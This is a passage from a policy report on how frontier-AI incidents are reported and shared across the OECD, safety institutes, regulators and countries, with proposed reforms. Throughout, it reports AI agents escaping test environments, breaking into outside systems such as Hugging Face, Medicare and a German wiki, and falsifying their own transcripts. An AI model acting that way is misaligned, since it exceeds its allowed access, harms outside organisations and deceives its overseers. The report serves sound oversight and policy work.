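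| Link | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Company answers under the Hiroshima Code to AIM | Shared people or vocabulary only | The OECD runs both, but AIM draws on news articles |
| Institute findings to AIM | Documented flow, through the press | AIM has entries based on news about British findings |
| Statutory reports to institutes | Documented flow in the EU; nothing found elsewhere | OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU AI Office |
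| Statutory reports to AIM | Shared people or vocabulary only | A European Commission official co-chaired the OECD's expert group |
| Statutory reports to other countries | Nothing found | California's list of permitted recipients leaves out foreign governments |
| Incident information between members of the Network | Nothing found | The Network's published work concerns testing |

### Two OECD projects with separate inputs

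The OECD lists AIM and the Hiroshima reporting framework in the same menu on its AI website, but a company's answer to the framework could enter AIM only if a newspaper reported on it. Most answers describe procedures, so they contain no incident to report.

In their 2025 paper, Perset and colleagues left comparing their incident format with the G7 questionnaire to future work. They wrote that understanding how the two align would encourage more countries to use the format. The OECD does not appear to have published such a comparison since, and version 2.0 of the questionnaire still has no place to file an incident.

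AIM feeds into policy debate. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on the OECD's policy blog on 4 December, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) cite an AIM entry on agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google that escaped their test environments. Giving their own views, they argue that governments often cannot estimate how likely or severe an AI risk is, so they should reduce society's vulnerabilities and limit how far harm can spread. They write that the difficulty is partly due to companies knowing more than policymakers.

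Connecting the OECD's two collections could narrow that gap slightly. Suppose the developer in the invented hospital case had written in its Hiroshima report that senior managers hear about serious incidents within a day. If a later AIM entry reported that the company took two months to notice the intrusion, the mismatch would be a reason to question the company. The OECD would hold both documents, but without a link between them, readers would have to find and compare them themselves.

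### Newspapers as the connection

AIM's entries on the Loss of Control Observatory, which Britain's AISI funds, and on the British test of OpenAI's GPT-6 models came from news coverage. Information about the institute's work can therefore reach AIM without any agreement between the institute and the OECD.

Details can change as information passes between channels. In its July tests, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* gave the number of runs correctly but also referred to "around 19 scenarios", which sounds like 19 separate runs. AIM's model writes its summaries from three news articles, so a mistake like this could end up in an entry even though AISI's account is public and correct.

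The press route also fails when nobody publishes. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after The Wall Street Journal had asked for comment. Until then, AIM had no news reports of the incident to collect.

### Where statutory reports go

The EU AI Office links a reporting law to the Network because it has a role in both. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face intrusion, and that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. Whether or not the law required OpenAI to report the intrusion, a member of the Network received the report and acted on it.

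There is no public record that the office told other members what the report contained, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules would limit what it could tell them. It is also unclear whether the same staff handle incident reports and work with the Network. If not, the report may have stayed in one department.

California's reports could reach the American institute, because Cal OES, the state agency that receives them, is allowed to share them with the federal government. There is no sign that it has done so, and it may not have received any qualifying reports yet. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the beginning of 2027, and Fischer and Presta note that both use essentially the same definition as California, with a 72-hour deadline. Three states will then have comparable reports about the same few companies, but California's law does not expressly permit Cal OES to send its reports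 to the other two.

Within the EU, a developer may also have to report to national authorities, so a single incident could reach several governments. Outside the EU, the closest thing to a link between countries is the channel that the United States and China agreed in September to set up, and no report through it has become public. In the Medicare case, the information crossed a border only because OpenAI emailed the Australian government directly.

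Statutory reports and AIM entries would in principle be fairly easy to combine, because the AI Act's four kinds of serious incident closely follow the OECD's four kinds of harm, with a higher threshold for most of them. The obstacle is confidentiality. AIM plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, but these would cover only what an authority had already chosen to publish.

### What the members of the Network exchange

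AISI's accounts of the Network's meetings cover joint tests and methods of evaluation, not incident reports.

The method of the World Internet Conference's November 2026 comparison of 24 countries suggests the same conclusion. The comparison used the Network's announcements as evidence of joint research and testing. To find out which countries warn each other about AI risks, it used other sources, such as the membership lists of FIRST and APCERT, which are networks of computer emergency teams.

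The Medicare breach also shows that belonging to the Network doesn't guarantee that an institute will hear about an incident promptly. Australia's institute is a member, yet it heard about the breach nine days after staff at another Australian agency had read OpenAI's email. Members may well warn each other privately, for example by phone, which would leave no public trace. But if such calls are the main channel, whether a warning reaches an institute depends on personal contacts.

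### The people behind the shared vocabulary

The institutions have had closer contact through people than through data. Perset and colleagues name four co-chairs of the OECD's expert group on AI incidents:

- Irina Orssich of the European Commission
- Elham Tabassi of NIST
- Mark Latonero of the US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called
- Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute, a Slovenian research centre

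The paper also thanks officials from Japan, Canada, France, Germany, India and Brazil, among others, and experts from the Dutch data protection authority, IBM and Microsoft. Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database also contributed. The OECD and the database work together on how their collections can complement each other, and the OECD expected to learn from the database's vetting process when it opened AIM to submissions.

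OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have the best evidence about frontier models, but they are not among the named contributors to the form's design. They may have commented through the business association that advises the OECD.

The group's two tasks were to define and classify incidents and to track real ones through AIM. Since AIM uses news articles, neither task required officials to bring confidential reports to a meeting. The group's contacts have also changed, with Tabassi having left NIST for Brookings by February 2026, according to Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026). Informal calls between colleagues may not continue after such a move, although a shared definition can remain in use.

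### How 24 countries compare

The World Internet Conference has one measure for receiving and sharing incident reports within a country and another for warning other countries. Its researchers looked for public evidence on each and sorted countries into five tiers, from S at the top to D. They describe countries in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

| | Incident reporting and near-miss sharing | Cross-border notification and exercises |
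|---|---|---|
| Evidence sought | An official reporting channel; a legal duty; coverage of near misses; arrangements to pass information to other institutions or the public; a published record of handling a specific incident; an official response to a case in a public database | Membership of a computer emergency network; an information-sharing arrangement that covers AI; a joint notice or guidance with a foreign body; a multinational exercise with an AI scenario |
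| Minimum for tier A | Channel, legal duty and a handled incident | Exercise, plus an arrangement or a joint notice |
| Minimum for tier S | The above, arrangements to pass information on, and either near misses or an official response | Arrangement, joint notice and exercise |
| Countries in tier S or A | 6 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

The first result is weaker evidence of sharing than the measure's name suggests. A country with an official reporting channel, a reporting law and one published case reaches tier A even if the authority passes its reports to nobody and ignores near misses. A country that has arrangements to pass information on but no reporting law stays in tier B. The six may therefore include countries that don't share reports and leave out some that do.

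The second measure has a similar weakness. A country can reach tier A by joining a multinational exercise and co-signing general guidance, without ever telling another government about an actual incident. A country that has a sharing agreement and regularly issues joint warnings stays in tier B if it has not joined an exercise.

Even by these lenient criteria, only about a quarter of the countries qualify, while 14 of the 24 reach the top two tiers for taking part in international bodies, standards work and joint evaluations. Governments evidently find it easier to join international work on AI safety than to agree on who should contact whom after a break-in.

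In this comparison, researchers counted an arrangement as absent if they found no public evidence of it, so confidential exchanges could not raise a country's score. They also excluded general cybersecurity rules that do not mention AI, although a government might use those rules to report an agent's intrusion. The data end on 31 August 2026, before the agreement between the United States and China. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the project, and its contributors include staff from AI developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent. The project publishes no overall ranking, which is sensible because the scores depend heavily on what each government puts online.

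### Why the channels stay apart

McGregor hoped that companies and governments would build their own collections and exchange data with his. He named the organisation behind the database the Responsible AI Collaborative for that reason. In June 2026, after eight years of work, he wrote that this had not happened as he had hoped.

McGregor attributes the companies' absence mainly to liability, because the other side in a lawsuit can demand a company's internal records of harm. An honest analysis of why a chatbot failed a suicidal teenager would help engineers prevent the next case, but the family's lawyers could also use it against the company. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. That might make their own products safer, but other developers would not learn from the incidents.

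His explanation fits chatbot harm better than the intrusions of 2026. Fischer and Presta point out that the main American hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. They add that most known attacks exposed no personal data. A hacked company could still sue for its costs, but that is a smaller threat than thousands of lawsuits over injured teenagers. Liability also does not always keep companies silent, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have published long reports about their agents' break-ins.

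McGregor notes that American agencies collect data on plane crashes, adverse reactions to drugs and dangerous consumer products, but have no tradition of doing so for harm caused by software.

Secrecy also has legitimate uses. According to Eurasia Review's opinion piece, publishing the steps of an attack, personal data or the weaknesses of an active defence could create new risks. Competitors that share commercial information must also avoid breaking competition law. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its members' exchange to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust rules. Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, such as improving safeguards and model evaluations, but these do not include forwarding it to a government or a public database.

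That exchange already links developers, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that it led to concrete security improvements in its first year. The Forum gives no examples, so outsiders cannot judge how large the improvements were. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group around Nvidia, announced plans in August for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Unless the two groups cooperate, a developer in one may miss a warning it needs from the other.

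None of these reasons explains why the OECD has not connected AIM with the Hiroshima answers, since both are public. A more likely explanation is that AIM is meant to track press reports of harm, while the questionnaire is meant to let organisations describe good practice. The OECD may also worry that companies would stop volunteering answers if it placed them beside reports of their failures.

### A fault or a division of work?

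The strongest argument for keeping these channels separate is the Frontier Model Forum's worry that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty. An engineer who notices something odd could warn colleagues at other companies within hours, but not if lawyers had to approve every warning first. AISI's access to models without their safeguards depends on similar trust.

Separate sources can also be checked against each other. Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, which the company had not disclosed. If AIM, the institutes and the regulators all relied on developers' reports, a case that a developer left out would be missing everywhere. Combining sources carelessly could also add to AIM's duplicate entries, since a regulator's file and a newspaper article may describe the same break-in under different names.

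The argument against the present arrangement is that nobody has complete information about incidents. Grobelnik, who co-chaired the OECD's group, said of current monitoring that "we don't have any notion of causality", according to Business Standard. This is because monitoring relies on the press, while the evidence of causes is in developers' logs and sometimes in confidential reports. In an open letter, more than 400 scientists called for an international body that would receive reports of every security incident involving a containment failure, with records that would eventually become public. They argued that learning and accountability require this openness, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

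In the hospital case, the institute might know that the model guesses passwords, the developer might know that it once used a guessed password on a real server, and the hospital might know that someone logged in from an unfamiliar address. Each has a good reason to keep its full records private, but a short notice would be enough for the hospital to recognise what happened, and the institute could learn from a single sentence that the behaviour it found in testing has occurred on a real system.

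The arguments for separation justify collecting information in different ways and strictly limiting who sees the details, but not withholding news of a confirmed break-in from the people who could act on it. A short notice can inform them without revealing trade secrets or the method of attack.

Such a notice might have helped AISI this summer. In late May, OpenAI staff noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission and using a message board. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. Four days later, AISI's agents, some of them running on an OpenAI model, began acting against outsiders. No public record shows that OpenAI had warned AISI about what it saw in May. A warning in early June would have given AISI seven weeks instead of four days to reconsider its set-up, though it might have gone ahead anyway, since it had given its agents internet access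 on purpose.

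## What changes would make frontier-model failures visible across borders?

With lower legal thresholds for reporting, regulators would learn of more failures, but foreign governments might still not hear about them. Even if the Medicare breach had counted as a critical safety incident in California, OpenAI would have reported it to the state's disaster agency, which has no express permission to forward the report to the Australian government. A reform therefore has to specify who in the affected country is told, as well as which events developers must report.

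A GovAI policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote after the Hugging Face intrusion contains the broadest set of proposals. Several of its seven recommendations would produce information that other countries could use, though none is specifically about informing them.

### Events below the legal thresholds

GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The developer in the hypothetical hospital case would then have to report the intrusion, even though the agent harmed nobody and was still being tested.

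The evidence for including near misses comes from other industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, reviews nine industries in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. In one hospital study it cites, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events. If frontier models fail in similar proportions, a law that requires reports only of serious harm would miss nearly all of the evidence.

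Those proportions are also the main objection, because hundreds of extra reports for every harmful event would take up developers' time and could make the few that matter hard to find. The problem may be worse for AI than for hospitals, since one faulty test can run in hundreds of copies. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, offers a partial answer. It requires firms to combine related IT incidents that share a root cause, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Under a similar rule for AI, an attack by 700 agents on one company would produce one report.

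A precise trigger would also limit the number of reports. Wei and Heim describe how companies have used vague triggers to avoid reporting. When the American road-safety regulator was unclear about which documents car makers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that problems were safety-related, and one later recalled cars for problems the regulator had already identified. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key.

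The phrase "serious near miss" would leave similar room for interpretation. A better rule might cover any case where an agent enters an outside system without permission or defeats a control meant to contain it. That would include the hospital, Medicare and Hugging Face cases but exclude a case where a model invents a figure in a test. NIST, NSA and CISA's "control incident" is already close to this definition, but their practices are voluntary.

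Reporting duties can change behaviour. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. But that study concerned cybersecurity, and Wei and Heim did not weigh the overall costs of AI incident reporting against its benefits. A duty to report near misses is still worth a trial, limited to a narrow set of events, and the authorities should publish how many of the reports they could use.

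### Giving investigators something to work with

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The outside researchers could not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion, but an investigator with legal powers could have asked about it.

The National Transportation Safety Board is such an investigator for American transport. It examines accidents but has no regulatory authority, and it lets outside experts and interested parties take part. Wei and Heim say that companies are more willing to participate because they gain access to information about the accident. In AI, that access would be a problem because the interested parties would include the developer's rivals, and the file would contain trade secrets and working methods of attack. The investigator could keep rivals out until the findings were ready,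 but they would then get the warning later.

Investigators also need records, and GovAI proposes that governments specify which data developers must preserve. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, a vendor's newsletter and so only a rough guide, describes SAFE, an industry proposal with nine categories of evidence. These include prompts, tool calls, permissions and human approvals of actions. Such records can contain customers' private data and are expensive to store and search, so a duty to keep everything indefinitely would be hard to defend. Developers could keep routine logs for a short period and extend that period as soon as they suspect an incident.

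Leaving the choice to companies is also a problem, because those that fear lawsuits may deliberately document less. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their own transcripts, so developers would need to keep at least one copy that agents cannot change.

Another recommendation, GovAI's call for "more reliable agent attribution", would help victims identify whose agent they are dealing with. Hugging Face could not work that out from its own logs. Attribution could involve, for example, an identifier in an agent's web requests that a victim can look up. But an agent that has escaped its test environment may no longer carry the identifier, and an attacker could copy one to blame somebody else. Anyone running an openly available model could remove it. Attribution would work best for agents that stray during ordinary research, as in the Medicare case.

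GovAI's last recommendation is that developers plan how to fix failures, that someone check whether they did, and that the industry share the lessons. A check might have shown OpenAI in early July that its fixes had not kept agents off the internet. But attackers can learn from the same lessons. Wei and Heim distinguish security flaws, which are risky to publicise, from safety hazards, which others need to hear about, but an agent's break-in involves both. Developers could warn each other that agents may escape through a package server, but withhold the commands the agents used.

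### How aviation separates learning from enforcement

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems on seven design choices. They find that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because a choice that helps one often hurts the other. American aviation therefore has a separate route for each. Pilots and other staff can report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because NASA does not regulate airlines. Airlines must report certain accidents to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration.

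| Design choice | ASRS | Mandatory accident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Aviation staff to NASA | Airlines to the FAA |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety |
| Must harm have occurred? | No | Generally, since the duty covers certain accidents and collisions |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Required by law |
| Anonymity | NASA removes identifying details | The regulator knows the airline |
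| After the report | Feedback on hazards | Possible regulatory action |

The FAA cannot use ASRS reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim say it has brought out information unavailable elsewhere.

Copying it is harder than it looks. The American rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, and only 23 of 800 railway companies took part. Some of those left because they thought it ineffective. A government could avoid this problem in AI by requiring the few frontier developers to join, but other differences would remain:

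- Removing a pilot's name leaves thousands of possible authors, whereas an unusual AI incident may point to one company even without a name.
- Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost none.
- Aviation incidents stay within aviation, while the same model can fail in a hospital, a bank and a government portal.
- The FAA works very closely with the industry, and a similar relationship in AI could let companies capture their regulator.

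A confidential route would still suit an engineer who notices a worrying pattern and has nobody to tell outside the company. It is a poor fit for a confirmed break-in, because the victim needs to know who did it.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from some consequences of what it reports. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports, and even before the recent intrusions, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed protection from liability. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if opponents in a lawsuit could not obtain the reports. The physicians were predicting their own behaviour, and a company with a legal department may behave differently. But Sean McGregor also gives fear of lawsuits as the main reason AI companies avoid public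 databases.

A safe harbour for developers who report incidents would reduce accountability. If a hospital's patients sued over an AI agent's actions, the developer's report might be the only account of what the agent did. A safe harbour that covered the incident itself would let the developer escape liability by reporting it. A narrower one could keep the report out of court while leaving the logs available and the patients' claims intact. The protection could lapse if the developer reported late or left out something important. Companies would find these terms less attractive, but it is hard to justify more generous ones for some of the world's most valuable companies when the victims may be patients.

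*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests that developers pay a kind of bond before joining a voluntary framework and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. The bond would not affect victims' rights, but it would have to be very large to influence a frontier developer.

### When should other countries hear about an incident?

Gomez and colleagues from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce designed eight criteria for this decision. The first two are whether AI was a cause and whether the case falls into an excluded field, such as military use. The third calls for immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm, if a model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if its weights have been stolen, or if the developer has lost control of it.

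For other cases, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and judges them together. The remaining criteria are how severe the harm is, whether it takes several countries to contain it, whether it causes irreversible damage across borders, and whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that others may share. The result is "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer support) or "discard".

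The third criterion is modeled on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of diseases such as smallpox. The same reasoning applies well to stolen weights, because the developer can see the theft but not what the thief does next. By the time anyone confirms harm, it may be too late to intervene.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases, escalating five, issuing alerts for two and discarding three. Weapons assistance and loss of control are both grounds for immediate escalation, yet they discarded an alleged ricin plot and issued only an alert for an autonomous agent pursuing misaligned goals. The outcome evidently depends on how the assessor interprets those terms. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado acknowledge that loss of control is weakly defined. They also warn that spotting patterns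 across developers requires shared definitions and data-sharing agreements that do not yet exist.

Continuous harm also makes it hard to decide when to issue an alert. If chatbots are worsening some users' mental health in every country at once, the criteria for cross-border spread are always met, and a permanent alert is useless. Gomez and colleagues suggest that governments track such harm against a baseline, as banks do with fraud losses, and warn each other when the rate changes abnormally.

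On 13 October 2026, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that Singapore and many other countries wanted "full transparency immediately" from AI companies, in real time, according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency*. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI responded two days later by promising to notify once "confident" and said it was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a timeline.

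Both positions have a weakness. Real-time notice will include false alarms, and a government that gets too many may stop reading the notices. No external test defines "confident", so a company can investigate for a month without breaking its promise.

### The triggers applied to the Medicare breach

The table counts back from OpenAI's email of 10 September and assumes that the company discovered the breach on 12 August, the latest possible date.

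| Trigger | Would it require notice? | Due date | Days before the actual email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's real-time notice, counted from discovery | Yes | 12 August | 29 |
| Immediate escalation under Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Only if the breach counts as loss of control | 12 August | 29 |
| A near-miss duty with New York's 72 hours | Yes | 15 August | 26 |
| A near-miss duty with California's 15 days | Yes | 27 August | 14 |
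| An alert under Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Probably, as a near miss relevant to other countries | No fixed date | – |
| OpenAI's "once confident" | Yes, when OpenAI decides | No fixed date | – |
| Current California law | No | – | – |

The two near-miss rows combine GovAI's wider scope with existing state deadlines, because GovAI's recommendations do not specify a number of days. Having a fixed deadline matters more here than its exact length, since even the slowest of the rules with a deadline would have saved Australia two weeks.

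None of these rules, however, would have shortened the time OpenAI took to notice, which was up to 55 days. Only better detection could do that, such as the live monitoring behind OpenAI's quick warning to New South Wales. A law that sets a notice period without requiring monitoring would not shorten this longer delay, and might even give developers a reason not to look for failures.

The law would also need to require direct notice to the affected organisation and its government, because a state deadline would have produced a report only to officials in California or New York. Each government would need a staffed contact point to receive these notices, which would have helped Australia with OpenAI's email. The US Coast Guard runs a comparable service that takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes them to the right agency.

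### The American–Chinese channel

On 25 September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments' texts were nearly identical, but the White House wrote "SI incidents" where Beijing wrote "AI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The announcement did not specify a starting date, which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

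Experts disagree about what would likely trigger a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Chan's higher bar is probably more realistic for two rivals, because each warning also reveals something about the sender's models.

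Triolo also points out that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The US government cannot share information about incidents it hasn't heard of, and federal law doesn't require companies to report serious ones.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as agreed, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff it and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

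Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Bessent said they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions by AI. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI in general. Neither report mentions a working incident channel.

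### Singapore's smaller plan

Singapore had meanwhile followed its earlier demand with a proposal. On 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a small reporting pilot at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, hosted by Finland and Norway. Participants would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. The pilot could include near misses that existing laws do not cover, and reports from governments and businesses that use the models. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* mentions no host or starting date for the pilot.

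Of the plans for exchange between countries, this is the most practical, because it needs no treaty and could quickly show whether officials can use the reports. Its weakness is that the participating governments cannot compel a developer to cooperate. Singapore itself has been cautious about compulsion: its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told Parliament that a rigid requirement could lead companies to share less, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*. She was talking about access to models, where a developer can offer the bare minimum, so her argument applies less to a duty to disclose a known break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome laws requiring them to report data breaches by their agents.

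Singapore was also reviewing in October whether it needed further reporting arrangements, and it signed an agreement with Anthropic that covers technical exchanges on incident response.

### Who could host a shared system?

| | OECD | The Network | A new body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Mostly rich democracies; neither China nor Singapore belongs | Nine countries and the EU, including Singapore and Kenya but not China | Any country willing to join |
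| Access to secrets | AIM uses public news, and the OECD has no right to see developers' logs | Some members test unreleased models, under arrangements of their own | Depends on its founding agreement |
| Legal power over developers | None | None as a group; the EU AI Office has powers under EU law | Only what its members grant |

The OECD already has a reporting format and is developing open submissions, so it could collect anonymised cases and look for patterns across countries. It is less suited to handling urgent notices about unrepaired weaknesses.

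The Network is better placed to handle those notices, since its members have technical staff and some already work with confidential material. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends giving safety institutes formal mandates for responding to crises, which would fit this role. But if a notice sent to one institute reached a regulator through another, developers might stop giving institutes their unreleased models, so the Network would need a written rule on who may use a notice and for what. The Network would still have no contact with China.

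A new body could include China and have real powers, as the scientists who signed the open letter hope. Governments would have to agree to it first, but on 19 November Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chatham House suggests drafting treaty texts in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly after a crisis. This is sensible preparation, but it would not warn them of the crisis.

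The quickest option would be a pilot among willing members of the Network, using the OECD's format but requiring the developer's name and model version. A permanent system could later adopt a rule from nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires countries to have a national reporting system before they join its international one. Under that rule, the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, would first have to pass a federal reporting law.
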